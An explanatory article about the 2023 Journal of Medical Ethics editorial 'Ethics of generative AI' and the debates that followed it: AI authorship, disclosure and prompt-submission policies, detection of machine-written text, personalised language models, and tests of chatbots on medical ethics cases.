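# "Ethics of generative AI": the 2023 Journal of Medical Ethics editorial by Hazem Zohny, John McMillan and Mike King

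## What the editorial said and when it appeared

*Ethics of generative AI* is a two-page editorial by the bioethicists Hazem Zohny, John McMillan and Mike King. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* published it online on 24 January 2023, when McMillan was the journal's editor-in-chief. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content in response to a request. The best-known example that winter was ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier, on 30 November 2022.

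Medical ethics journals publish very little except written argument. Their contributors seldom run trials or work in laboratories, and readers judge them on how well they draw distinctions, give reasons and answer objections. A program that could write passable prose on any subject therefore raised questions about the journals' own articles, as well as about its use in hospitals and clinics. Somebody still had to answer for an article that a machine had helped to write, and it was not obvious whether a machine could do ethics well at all.

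### The publication record

An editorial is a short opinion piece, not a research article, and is often written by a journal's own editors. It reports no experiment, so readers can test its reasoning but have no data to re-analyse. The journal received the manuscript on 9 January 2023 and accepted it the same day, which is consistent with the common practice of publishing editorials without sending them to outside referees. Journals put their rules on authors' use of AI in their author instructions, which many were rewriting in the weeks and months after January 2023. An editorial does not set those rules, even when the editor-in-chief signs it.

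MEDLINE, the main index of medical journals, lists the editorial in volume 49, issue 2, pages 79 to 80, dated February 2023. The journal's page gives 18 May 2023 as the day the issue went online. Citations may therefore date the editorial to January, February or May.

The library record for Zohny and colleagues' editorial lists the full text as available under licence, and neither that record nor MEDLINE includes an abstract. The open records give the editorial's title, dates and authors but not its argument, so no claim or recommendation is attributed to it here. The account of ChatGPT below is background, not a summary of the authors' views.

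By 9 January the public had been using ChatGPT for 40 days. A preprint (a paper that its authors post before peer review) had already reported ChatGPT's results on the American medical licensing exam. But OpenAI did not release the next model, GPT-4, until March, and most of the journal policies on AI that later writers argue over did not yet exist. It would be unfair to fault the editorial for missing evidence that arrived in the spring, and odd to treat a forecast from January as if it rested on that evidence.

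### The authors

McMillan, the corresponding author, is a professor at the University of Otago's Bioethics Centre in Dunedin, New Zealand. The Journal of Medical Ethics' *Editorial Board* page lists him as editor-in-chief. Wikiwand's *Journal of Medical Ethics*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, dates his term from 2018 to 2025, so he held the post when the editorial appeared. He had written a book about how bioethicists argue, *The Methods of Bioethics* (2018), and he wrote about the same subject in *Generative AI and Ethical Analysis* (October 2023).

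Zohny's affiliation is less clear. MEDLINE lists all three authors at Otago's Bioethics Centre, but nearly all the other evidence places him at Oxford. The Portobello Bookshop's *Hazem Zohny Editor* describes him as a research fellow in bioethics at the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, with interests in the goals of medicine, human enhancement, and the use of brain interventions to prevent crime. Philosophie.ch's *Hazem Zohny* page lists him as a co-editor of *Rethinking Moral Status* (2021), a collection on which beings count morally and how much. According to the University of Oxford, he hosted an ethics seminar at St Cross College on 26 January 2023, two days after the editorial came out, and another that March on whether AI is bad for democracy. He may have held a second post at Otago. MEDLINE may also have given all three authors the corresponding author's address, since the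 journal's own page prints only McMillan's.

His tie to the journal is clearer. The editorial board page names him as one of three social media editors. On the journal's blog, which BMJ hosts, the listed posts under his account date from June 2018 to at least March 2025. They fill 43 pages at about ten posts a page, which makes more than 400, on subjects from artificial wombs to doping in tennis. The listing does not name the writer of each post, but there are so many that he was probably posting other people's work as well as his own.

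King was also at Otago's Bioethics Centre. In a post on the journal's blog, King (2019) remarked that there could be a separate ethics for almost anything, including movie producers, each with its own issues and perhaps its own specialised theories. His remark is relevant to the title *Ethics of generative AI*, because one can hold that text-writing machines need their own ethics, or that the old rules about honesty and credit already cover them and only need to be applied.

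Almost exactly a year later, Zohny and McMillan published a second editorial on the subject with two new co-authors. *Generative AI and medical ethics* (Zohny, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) described the state of the field at that time.

### ChatGPT in January 2023

ChatGPT was a web page with a text box where users typed a question or instruction in ordinary language. It replied with a few paragraphs, which users could then ask it to make shorter or more formal, or to rewrite with the opposite conclusion. OpenAI offered it for free. It passed 100 million users within about two months, while TikTok took nine months and Instagram more than two years.

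The January 2023 version of ChatGPT handled only text. It could not search the web, and OpenAI had trained it on text that ended in 2021. If a user asked for references, it would supply them in the proper format, but some of the papers did not exist.

An exam result drew doctors' attention to ChatGPT. *Can ChatGPT Be Considered an Author of a Medical Article?* (Ide, Hawke and Nakayama, 2023) reports that its marks were around the pass level on the United States Medical Licensing Exam, which doctors must pass to practise in the country, and that Americans were soon discussing its use in healthcare. The result was striking for a general-purpose program, but it is weaker evidence about clinical work because exam questions, unlike patients, come with the relevant facts written up and a known correct answer.

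The preprint that reported the exam result also listed ChatGPT as its third author. Ide and colleagues count at least four scientific papers that credited it as an author, some of them in medicine and nursing. The first practical dispute over ChatGPT was whether journals should allow this, and they settled it quickly.

### How a language model produces text

ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI built it from a refined version of GPT-3, an earlier model with 175 billion parameters. Parameters are the numbers inside a model that are adjusted during training.

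The procedure is easier to follow in steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which for GPT-3 has about 50,000 entries. After "The patient is allergic to", it might give "penicillin" a probability of 0.4, "peanuts" 0.1, "latex" 0.05, and almost nothing to "Tuesday" (these numbers are only an illustration). The program then draws one token, more or less at random but in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the whole calculation again on the longer text. A reply of 300 words is the result of several hundred such rounds. In symbols, the probability of a whole passage of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_n$ is the product of the probabilities at each step:

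$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Training uses the same calculation on text that people have already written. At each position, the model computes a probability for the token that actually comes next, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. After a very large number of these adjustments, the model has learned grammar, tone, the usual structure of a scientific abstract and many facts, because all of these help it predict the next token. OpenAI then added a second stage to make the model useful in conversation. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own attempts, and OpenAI trained the model towards the answers they preferred.

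The model does not look anything up in this loop. It computes which continuation is probable given the text before it. Probable sentences are often true, because people have correctly written down facts such as the capital of France or the symptoms of measles many thousands of times. They are less reliably true for details that appear rarely in the training text, such as the dose of an uncommon drug or the page number of an article. The model still produces a token with the right form, because the form is common, but the content may be wrong. This is how it can invent a reference that looks exactly like a real one. For a medical journal, this is a worse failure than clumsy prose, which a careful reader would notice.

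### Why copied-text checkers miss it

Publishers and universities had used plagiarism software for years before ChatGPT. It compares the wording of a submitted text with a database of existing texts (published articles, web pages, earlier student essays) and reports the passages that match. It detects copying well because two people almost never write the same fifteen or twenty words in a row by accident.

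Plagiarism software does poorly against a language model for the same reason. The model picks each word afresh, so its sentences are mostly new. Even if it had only three acceptable choices at each of 20 successive words, it could produce $3^{20}$ different sentences, about 3.5 billion, and the chance that the one it produces is in a database is tiny. Models do sometimes reproduce well-known passages that occur many times in their training text, and a checker will catch those. But a student or researcher who asked ChatGPT for an ordinary paragraph in January 2023 got one that matched nothing. In one early experiment, scientific abstracts written by ChatGPT scored as more original on plagiarism software than genuine ones, although the data in ChatGPT's abstracts were all made up.

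Human readers did somewhat better, though not well enough for an editor to rely on. *Opportunities and Challenges for ChatGPT and Large Language Models*, a review of their uses in biomedicine, reports that readers in that experiment identified 68% of the generated abstracts but also flagged 14% of the human ones as machine-made. If a journal's editors were exactly as accurate and one in ten submissions came from a machine, then out of 1,000 submissions they would correctly flag 68 of the 100 generated ones and wrongly flag 126 of the 900 written by people. Nearly two in three of the flagged submissions would be human-written. The readers in the experiment also knew that some of the abstracts were fakes, a warning that editors don't ordinarily get.

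Other tools look for statistical signs of machine writing instead of copied passages. One such detector did well in the same experiment. Given a generated abstract and a genuine one, both chosen at random, it would score the generated one as more machine-like about 94% of the time. But the generated abstracts were unedited, and a researcher who used ChatGPT for a first draft would normally rework the text by hand before submitting it, so this result is little evidence of how well the detector would work on such papers. A detector's score is also a probability, which is weak grounds for accusing a colleague of misconduct.

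Peer review could not be relied on to catch machine-written text either. MDU's *How to avoid allegations of plagiarism in the age of AI*, advice from a British body that defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, describes a paper on AI and academic honesty that ChatGPT had written. Academics at Plymouth submitted it to show how hard it had become for universities to keep up, and the reviewers passed it for publication without knowing what had written it. One case does not show how often this happens, and these reviewers were not looking for machine text. Still, the one fairly dependable way for an editor in early 2023 to find out whether a program had written part of a manuscript was to ask the authors.

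## Who counts as the author, and what must be disclosed

In the first weeks after ChatGPT's release, a few researchers disclosed their use of it unprompted, by naming it as an author. One was O'Connor, whose editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice* listed O'Connor and ChatGPT in the byline. It discussed whether such tools would help nursing students to learn or to cheat. Roger Watson, the journal's editor-in-chief, later explained on the website of the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, that the journal had named ChatGPT for transparency. Its publisher, Elsevier, does not allow AI authors and screens out submissions that list one, but editorials go through the editor-in-chief instead, and Watson missed the problem. By the time the journal issued a correction, Nature's news pages had reported the story and it had spread widely.

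In this case, the byline disclosed ChatGPT's use, as a disclosure statement does now. But a byline also gives people credit for the work and makes them answerable for it, and it was doubtful whether ChatGPT deserved credit or could be held answerable.

### Why ChatGPT fails the authorship criteria

Most medical journals follow the criteria of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). To be an author, a contributor must meet all four:

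1. They made a substantial contribution to planning the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. They drafted the text, or revised it critically for its intellectual content.
3. They approved the final version.
4. They agreed to be accountable for the whole work, which means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Alser and Waisberg (2023), in *Concerns with the Usage of ChatGPT in Academia and Medicine*, applied the criteria to four papers that had credited a chatbot, including the nursing editorial. In three, the chatbot had written parts of the text, which met one criterion. The fourth was the preprint on the medical licensing exam. Its human authors had analysed ChatGPT's answers, so ChatGPT was closer to a research participant than an author. No chatbot had approved the final version of its paper or accepted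 responsibility for it.

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues were a little more generous in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (May 2023). They thought a language model could arguably meet the first two criteria. A user can also get it to produce words of approval, but those words do not commit anyone to answering for the research, and the model cannot be accountable. An author must meet every criterion, so better prose would not have made the model an author. If a reader had found an invented reference in the nursing editorial, O'Connor, unlike ChatGPT, could have been called to explain it and could have suffered professionally.

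The philosopher Neil Levy (2024) objected that many human authors fail the fourth criterion too, because in large medical collaborations often nobody understands every part of the paper well enough to answer for all of it. If journals dropped the demand for responsibility over entire studies, an AI could already qualify as an author. According to The Ethics Blog, Gert Helgesson and William Bülow replied that the demand is reasonable when interpreted realistically, and that an AI still cannot meet it. The wording of the criterion supports their reply, since it requires authors to see that questions get resolved, and a surgeon who cannot check the statistics can still get a statistician to do it.

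Nine editors of bioethics and humanities journals gave a different reason for excluding AI from authorship. In *Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues (2023) began with the usual argument that authors must be morally responsible and only persons can be. They conceded that this might seem to settle the question by stipulation, since a model might one day write as well as any human author. They answered that their journals exist not only to produce publishable papers but also to sustain a community of people who think responsibly about ethics in health care. This reason applies however good the models become, but it will not persuade an editor who thinks a journal's only job is to pick out good work.

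### Full blame, partial credit

McMillan co-wrote both the January editorial and the fourteen-author paper by Porsdam Mann and colleagues. The paper's main claim is that blame and credit have different requirements. People can deserve blame for a bad result they never intended if they were reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit for a good result only if they put in some effort, showed some talent or gave something up.

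Suppose a doctor writing a review article asks a language model for a paragraph on how to dose a drug in patients with kidney failure, and pastes in the reply without checking it. If the dose is wrong and a colleague relies on it, the doctor is to blame, because any competent author would have checked. If the paragraph is correct, the doctor deserves very little credit for it, even if it is the clearest in the article. A doctor who instead spent a week checking the figures against the trials and rewriting the paragraph would deserve credit for that work, and any remaining error would be easier to forgive.

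This mismatch between blame and credit can arise without AI, as when a politician's speechwriter invents a statistic. But language models will make it far more common, because they produce good text with almost no effort from the user. Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect "achievement gaps", where useful work gets done but no human can claim it as an achievement. A paper's listed authors could then be to blame for its errors without deserving much credit for the work, although a byline implies both.

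Three of the same authors later defended a more favourable view of heavy users of language models. In *Authorship without writing*, Hurshman, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) compare a person who directs a model to a senior author, typically a laboratory head who guides a project and leaves most of the writing to others. Many fields accept such people as authors. They argue that journals should therefore, under the right conditions, accept someone who used a model to generate a complete draft, or else rewrite their criteria. I find the comparison fair on who qualifies but less helpful on how much credit they deserve, because a senior author normally shares the byline with the junior colleagues who did the writing, while a person directing a model does not have to share it.

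### Contributors and guarantors

Another response is contributorship, in which a paper doesn't rely on the byline alone but lists who did what, such as designing the study, analysing the data or checking the references. The list could record that a model produced the first draft and that a named person verified it.

Brian Earp, one of the three editors-in-chief of the Journal of Medical Ethics, raised this option with colleagues in a 2026 editorial, most likely *Death, authorship and generative AI*, which was published with a call for commentaries in a related journal, JME Practical Bioethics. Ana Marušić, who has written on the history of authorship, replied on the BMJ medical ethics blog some time after 25 August 2026. Her first reaction was that "we have been here before", since Drummond Rennie and colleagues had proposed replacing authors with contributors in 1997. In a conference abstract,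 *Forward to the Past*, Marušić notes that contributorship still has not replaced authorship almost thirty years later. This doesn't refute the idea, but it suggests that something other than a lack of good arguments has prevented its adoption.

Contributor lists also have to be accurate. In another post on the blog, Boon-How Chew recalls sitting on committees that approved tidy contributorship statements with no way of knowing whether they were true.

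In *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, published on 27 July, Schüklenk (2026) argues that editors should stop investigating who wrote a paper. Udo Schüklenk, an editor of the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, thinks a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts professional consequences if they are false. He argues that reviewers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote the sentences, and that anonymous review already hides the authors' names from them. He leaves funders and hiring committees to decide who deserves credit.

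His proposal deals well with blame but less well with credit, because hiring committees rely on published bylines and usually know less than the editor about how a paper was written.

### What journals ask authors to disclose

In their 2023 statement, Kaebnick and colleagues wanted authors to describe how they had used AI, identify the content it generated, and disclose its use when in doubt. They argued that readers need to be on guard against errors and invented citations and to see where bias might have entered. They also worried about authors who train a model to imitate a living scholar. But they rejected *Science*'s stricter policy, a ban on AI-generated text, as too broad and perhaps impossible to enforce.

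BMJ's *AI use* policy covers all BMJ titles, including the Journal of Medical Ethics. Authors must state which AI technology they used, why they used it and what it did. BMJ suggests that they also consider summarising the input, the output and how they reviewed the output, and editors may ask for more. BMJ does not accept AI as an author, holds the human authors responsible for accuracy and plagiarism, and may reject a paper if its declaration of AI use is inadequate.

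In the June 2026 editorial *Normalising transparency*, the journal's three editors-in-chief and three colleagues argued for going further. They want every manuscript to come with a declaration about AI use, even if its authors used none. If everyone has to make a declaration, disclosing AI use looks less like admitting wrongdoing.

The philosophy journal *Ethics* adopted an AI policy in December 2025. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, authors commit plagiarism if they present a model's sentences or its list of objections as their own. They must disclose which tools they used and how. Naming the tool may not be enough, because an objection may come from a philosopher whose work was in the training data, and authors may need to identify that philosopher.

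Readers immediately disagreed about what the policy covered. One asked about giving ChatGPT an awkward sentence and choosing among its rewordings. Douglas Portmore, the editor-in-chief, thought this was acceptable even without acknowledgement, because the ideas were still the author's and, in his view, so were the words. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran had asked a model to write the code for a paper's diagrams, and Portmore thought this needed a note. Both answers are sensible, but an author could hardly have predicted them from the policy's wording.

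Medical journals largely agree on the basic rules. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* (2026) examined 100 journals, of which 84 mentioned AI in their guidelines. None of the 84 allowed AI authors, and 79 required disclosure. They agreed much less about using AI to write. Sixty-four allowed AI tools for manuscript writing, while 38 prohibited using them to generate content and 22 allowed it. An author who asks a model to turn notes into paragraphs could reasonably be unsure which rule applies.

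### Should authors submit their prompts?

Some scholars want authors to disclose every prompt they gave an AI tool and every reply it produced. Earp, Schüklenk and colleagues (2026) set out the case for this requirement and then reject it in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*.

Kendall (2025) described an academic who had published articles on seemingly unrelated topics, with a note that ChatGPT had "partially generated" the text and that he had edited it. He was arguably following the rules, but readers could not tell whether the model had written 1% of an article or all of it. Kendall would therefore require authors to provide their prompts and outputs even when they use AI only to polish their style. Teixeira da Silva and Daly (2026) compare prompts to the ethical approvals that accompany clinical trials, and want editors to have evidence instead of relying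 on the author's word, as they do now.

The strongest point in their favour, which Earp and colleagues accept, is that a language model won't complain when someone claims a paper they haven't earned. Before about 2023, that person had to deceive or collude with whoever had written the paper, and the writer could complain. A full record might also help reviewers spot invented references, or ideas the model had taken from someone else without credit.

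Earp and colleagues reply that dishonest authors would not declare their AI use. This is true, but it applies equally to the short declaration they support. They answer that even an imperfect rule can set a norm, as conflict-of-interest statements do. If so, the risk of evasion is not a decisive objection to the longer record on its own, and their argument depends on the record's extra burdens.

Those burdens could be considerable. An ordinary writing project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. Authors would have to find them, remove private material and anonymise the rest for review, and some otherwise honest people would decide it was easier to say nothing. With several co-authors and several models, the file could run to thousands of pages. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject have no training in judging such transcripts, and journals already struggle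 to find reviewers, so many files would probably go unread.

Earp and colleagues are especially concerned that researchers who expect others to see what they type may avoid naive questions or unpopular ideas. Their evidence is a 2026 study by Song and colleagues, who surveyed 245 people who shared chatbot accounts and interviewed 36 people, including 20 of the survey respondents. Participants reported avoiding personal or speculative topics, rewording their questions and deleting chats. The study did not look at academic writing, and people may well be shyer in front of a flatmate than an anonymous reviewer, but a similar effect on researchers is plausible. The burden would also fall more heavily on researchers who write in a second language or have disabilities that affect writing, who often have the most to gain from the tools.

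Another objection is that journals do not make human co-authors submit their emails and drafts. This objection is weaker, because a human co-author can protest about a false byline, whereas Kendall worries about cases where there is no one to protest.

Earp and colleagues instead propose that every author choose one of three statements: no generative AI, AI only for copyediting a human draft, or substantive use, which the author then describes. Authors would supply prompts when readers need them to judge the research, for example when a model analysed the data, and could choose to supply them in other cases. They would still have to explain how they met the authorship criteria, and journals would treat a false statement as misconduct. Medical ethics papers would rarely need to include prompts, because readers can usually assess an argument by reading it. Answering Kendall's question about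 credit would therefore depend mostly on trusting the author.

Several participants have changed their minds. In 2023 Porsdam Mann and colleagues recommended that authors submit prompts and the resulting text as an appendix, and did so themselves. Three of them, Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu, now oppose this as a general rule. Mohammad Hosseini and colleagues also asked for prompts in 2023. By 2025 they had moved further, arguing against mandatory disclosure in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025), partly because human and machine text are difficult to separate and disclosure risks bias against authors who are not native English speakers. Two co-authors of the 2025 paper, Kaebnick and Gordijn, had joined Hosseini in the editors' statement that authors should disclose when in doubt.

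Opinion has moved in more than one direction. In *Artificial intelligence ethics*, an editorial in a general practice journal, Burch and Dambha-Miller (2026) want authors to specify their prompts or parameters so that others can scrutinise the process. JMIR Publications takes a middle course by letting editors ask for prompts when they consider them relevant. This spares reviewers most of the reading, but it works only if authors have kept their prompts.

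### Can editors detect AI text, and do authors disclose it?

Many detectors rely on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. It comes from the same word-by-word probabilities that the model uses to write:

$$\text{perplexity}=P(w_1,\dots,w_n)^{-1/n}$$

If a model gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2, which is low and suggests that a machine wrote the text. If an author then replaces four of the tokens with words that each have a probability of 0.01, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 4.4. A few minutes of editing can therefore make machine text look more human. The measure can also mistake human writing for machine text, because a person who writes in plain, common phrases will score low. Schüklenk notes that detectors are known to make this mistake with the prose of non-native English speakers.

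Burch and Dambha-Miller opened their editorial with a paragraph by ChatGPT 5.2 and revealed this only in the next one. They strongly suspected that nobody would have detected it. They report that detectors do only slightly better than chance on lightly edited academic text, but the study they cite dates from 2023, and both the detectors and the models have changed since. Earp and colleagues, citing a 2025 survey of detection methods and a 2026 report in *Nature*, still describe the software's accuracy as limited. In *The use of generative AI tools in scientific publishing* (2026), David Tovey, co-editor of the Journal of Clinical Epidemiology, says he increasingly answers "I have no idea" when asked whether a contributor used AI.

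Plagiarism software sometimes catches copied phrases in machine text. Alser and Waisberg ran the ChatGPT passages from one of their four papers through three checkers, which individually matched between 5% and 33.8% of the text, and 48.9% combined. Some phrases came word for word from Wikipedia and LinkedIn. However, they tested only one paper this way, and matching phrases show only that the wording is unoriginal, which can also be true of human writing.

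Few authors tell editors that they used AI. In the largest count, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues (2026) examined 25,114 research manuscripts submitted to 49 journals and found that 5.7%, or about 1,430, disclosed AI use. Earlier studies had put use at between 28% and 76%. If those rates held for these manuscripts, between about one in thirteen and one in five users disclosed it. These are rough estimates, because the earlier studies covered other groups and researchers who use AI do not necessarily use it on every paper.

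Disclosure is rare in bioethics too. Earp and colleagues cite a study of 20 bioethics journals by Bobier and colleagues (2025), which found that only 12 of more than 1,000 papers published in 2024 mentioned using or not using AI. Most of the rest may have involved no AI, but readers can't tell without a statement.

Authors have some reason not to disclose that they used AI. Earp and colleagues point to experiments in which readers thought less of a piece of writing, or trusted its author less, once they learned that it was written with AI help. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, adds that journals rarely explain how they will treat a disclosure. Authors may fear that reviewers will mark down a polished manuscript if it discloses AI use, and that awkward English will count against them if they don't use AI.

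## Whether a language model can write good ethics

Readers can learn from a disclosure statement that a machine helped to write a paper, but they still have to judge whether the paper's ethics is any good. McMillan addressed the quality of such work in October 2023, in a three-page article in the *American Journal of Bioethics* that cites the January editorial. Its title refers to ethical analysis, which means working out what ought to be done by drawing distinctions, giving reasons and testing them against objections and cases. A language model can easily produce text in that form. If asked for three objections to a policy on organ donation, it will give three, and they will often be sensible. It is harder to say whether the text is ethical analysis if nobody has worked through the reasons and objections in it.

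McMillan uses the example of the Argentinian writer Jorge Luis Borges, who distinguished between Borges the living man and Borges the author, who has outlived him. McMillan asks what we should make of new works that a language model might write in Borges's style. If Borges had trained the model himself and was happy for it to continue after his death, McMillan thinks the causal connection might be strong enough to count those works as his. Of two identical stories, one could then be a work by Borges and the other an imitation, because of how they were produced. It is less obvious that an argument's origin matters in this way, since readers can examine its reasons whoever wrote them.

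### Training a model on one scholar's papers

McMillan was commenting on an experiment by Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *AUTOGEN*. They built personalised LLMs, which are language models further trained on one person's writings so that they write like that person. The team trained GPT-3 on their own published papers, making one model each for Porsdam Mann, Earp and Savulescu, and a fourth from the work of all three. They then gave the models the title and abstract of a real or hypothetical paper and had them draft the introduction.

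The team compared the drafts with those from unmodified GPT-3. Their models were more erratic, but many of their drafts were better in format, style, overall quality and new ideas. Quality tended to decline as the text got longer. *AUTOGEN and the Ethics of Co-Creation with Personalized LLMs*, their 2024 reply to McMillan and other commentators, reports that later versions built on GPT-3.5 were somewhat more coherent and handled unfamiliar prompts better.

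This is weak evidence that the models could do ethics. The evaluation was informal, and the team were judging imitations of their own work. Unmodified GPT-3 was also a weak baseline, because it lacked GPT-3.5's extra training in following instructions. Most importantly, an introduction usually needs less ethical analysis than the rest of a paper. The abstract already gives the question and often the answer, so the model only has to lead up to them. Drafting the section that answers objections would have been a harder test.

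The 2024 reply complicates McMillan's Borges example. Personalisation is a matter of degree, because the output draws on both the scholar's papers and the much larger body of text used to train the original model. Someone who has published only a few articles may get a model that writes mostly like other people, and its output would have only a weak causal connection to that person.

The philosopher Sven Nyholm doubted that the connection was enough even for a fully competent model. When other scholars write in the style of Saul Kripke, nobody thinks they have improved Kripke's own work. Nyholm would treat such a model's papers as the output of a digital twin, more like a co-author than a writing aid.

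### What Laacke and Gauckler think is missing

Laacke and Gauckler (2023) objected more broadly in a commentary titled *Why Personalized Large Language Models Fail to Do What Ethics is All About*. They see ethics as a critical, reflective practice that people carry out through discussion. It has to include the perspectives of the people a decision affects, whether through data about them, someone who speaks for them or empathy. They think language models cannot do this. A model trained on one scholar's papers will pick up that scholar's prejudices, blind spots and fallacies along with the style, and publishing more papers does not amount to moral progress.

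Suppose an ethicist has argued for years that relatives should stay out of the room during resuscitation because watching would traumatise them. She then talks to some relatives, learns that several found it worse to be kept outside, and changes her mind. A model trained on her old papers would keep making the old argument, and would probably write it very well.

Laacke and Gauckler doubted that language models could adequately summarise argumentative texts. In their reply, the AUTOGEN authors include a fair summary of the pair's commentary and reveal a few paragraphs later that Claude 2, a model made by Anthropic, wrote it. On blind spots, they answer that scholars who write by hand have them too, and that one could ask a model to look for them.

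Their answer about other people's perspectives is less successful. They cite studies in which models wrote better consensus statements from a range of opinions than humans did, and studies in which readers found a model's text at least as empathic as a human's. The readers' ratings do not help much, because a passage can sound empathic even if nobody has found out what the affected people think. The consensus statements are better evidence, since the model worked from views that people actually held. They suggest that a model can use testimony it is given. A person still has to work out whose testimony is missing, and in the resuscitation example that step changed the conclusion.

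Other commentators worried about the field as a whole. Resnik and Hosseini thought personalised models would make it easier to repackage old ideas, and Erler feared that scholars who rely on AI for inspiration would start to think alike. Zohny, the editorial's first author, was less worried, and argued that more uniform writing might even be an improvement, because academics are often obscure and language models are usually clear. He is probably right about the writing, but Erler was concerned that ideas would become more uniform, and ethics depends on somebody raising objections that everyone else has missed.

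### Whether AI makes arguments more creative

Vigeant (2024) is hopeful in *Generative AI and Argument Creativity*. She argues that picking well from a model's suggestions is itself creative, in reply to the common fear that the model will supply the thesis, the reasons and the objections and leave the human only to choose among them. She draws on Sharon Bailin, who argued in 1987 that assessing an argument is rarely mechanical and takes imagination.

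For example, a model might write that doctors must always tell patients their diagnosis because patients have a right to know. To assess this claim, the user has to do the inventive part, which is to think of a patient who has asked not to be told and decide whether people can give up a right to know.

Vigeant also thinks a language model can be a useful critic. Theorists of argument have long advised people to test their reasoning on someone else, but colleagues are often busy and may share the writer's biases, and people in groups sometimes keep quiet to avoid disapproval. The philosophers Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca suggested that writers instead imagine a "universal audience" of all reasonable people, but writers can imagine only the objections that occur to them. Vigeant would give this role to a language model. By Zohny's later account, the January editorial had already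 suggested using one as a devil's advocate.

Vigeant's conclusion depends partly on a modest standard of creativity. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history, and Vigeant adopts the first as her test. That is reasonable for a student essay, but a journal article needs arguments that are new to its readers. An author working with a chatbot could meet Vigeant's standard and still arrive at a position that others published decades ago.

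There is also some evidence that early models offered a rather narrow range of ethical perspectives by default. The bioethicist Vasiliki Rahimzadeh reports in *Ethicists Can Proactively Prepare for AI Systems* that ChatGPT applied alternative ethical frameworks only when she and her colleagues prompted it to. An outside critic is most useful to someone who has never heard of a framework, but such a user would not have known to ask for it. Current models may do better.

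### Tests on medical ethics cases

Several groups have tested models on medical ethics. In an early study, *From bytes to bedside* (2023), published in the Journal of Medical Ethics, Michael Balas and ten colleagues gave GPT-4 a limited number of dilemmas and had a panel of ethicists evaluate its answers. They found that it was good at identifying the main ethical concerns and giving procedural guidance, but that it applied principles mechanically and sometimes treated a person's emotional state as a direct measure of their capacity to make decisions. This mistake is serious because a terrified patient may fully understand an operation and still refuse it, and a doctor who took the fear as proof of incapacity could override a valid refusal.

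Ferrario and Biller-Andorno (2024) responded in *Curb your enthusiasm* with an imaginary bar conversation between a technology enthusiast and a medical ethicist. The ethicist grants that models can identify ethical issues but denies that they are experts. Models calculate word probabilities, with an element of chance that nobody fully controls, so a relevant answer does not prove that they understood the question. Experts also have traits such as conscientiousness, curiosity, perseverance and humility, which the ethicist thinks we cannot ascribe to a model.

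The point about probabilities explains how a model produces an answer but gives little indication of how good the answer is. The point about character matters more in practice, because a hospital relies on its ethicist to notice when a case is beyond them and find out more. In *Large language models in medical ethics*, the same authors recommend using models in two more limited ways, to search health records and the scientific literature for evidence that bears on a case, and to help students and junior doctors practise ethical reflection.

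By 2025 a newer model was doing very well on at least one test. In *Meet your new medical ethicist*, Sokol (2025), a medical ethicist and barrister, gave an honesty test for doctors to o3, a version of ChatGPT, on 22 May 2025. He had developed the test with a clinical psychologist. It has 22 real-life scenarios about telling the truth, and test-takers pick the best and worst response to each, for a maximum score of 44. Six professors of medical ethics, all of them also doctors, decided the correct answers.

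| Who took the test | Number | Score out of 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Medico-legal advisers and paralegals, July 2023 | 19 | median 40, mean 39.4 |
| Fourth-year medical students, November 2023 | 139 | median 41, mean 39.8 |
| Clinicians on Sokol's remedial ethics course | hundreds | mostly 39 to 42 |
| ChatGPT o3, May 2025 | one attempt | 43 |

ChatGPT lost only one mark, for failing to recognise that a requirement was mandatory, and corrected itself when Sokol pointed this out. Sokol keeps the scenarios secret, so ChatGPT had probably not seen them in training. But most people score close to the maximum, so the test does little to distinguish a competent adviser from an excellent one, and ChatGPT scored two marks more than the median student.

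Sokol has published only one scenario, which he dropped from the final version. In it, a doctor without insurance has a patient who needs a procedure. The best answer is to refer the patient to a suitable colleague, and the worst is to operate anyway. ChatGPT got both right, citing the British regulator's requirement that doctors have insurance. This scenario also suggests that some questions are fairly easy for anyone who knows the rules. Sokol concludes that ChatGPT is now a credible ethics adviser, though he still recommends a human second opinion on important matters.

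Researchers have since used larger sets of questions. In *Performance of GPT-4o and Claude in Medical Ethics Scenarios*, Desai, Gorsky and Zelenski (2026) took 200 ethical and legal questions from question banks for medical students and orthopaedic residents. They asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each question three times, to compare the models with students and residents. In *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025) at the Mayo Clinic used cases about patient autonomy to examine how far models and humans agree.

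Agreement with experts is a sensible standard for questions the experts have settled, and a model that failed it would be dangerous. It is less useful for judging the ethics papers that journals publish, because two papers on assisted dying can reach opposite conclusions and both be excellent. A paper that agreed with everyone would also contribute little.

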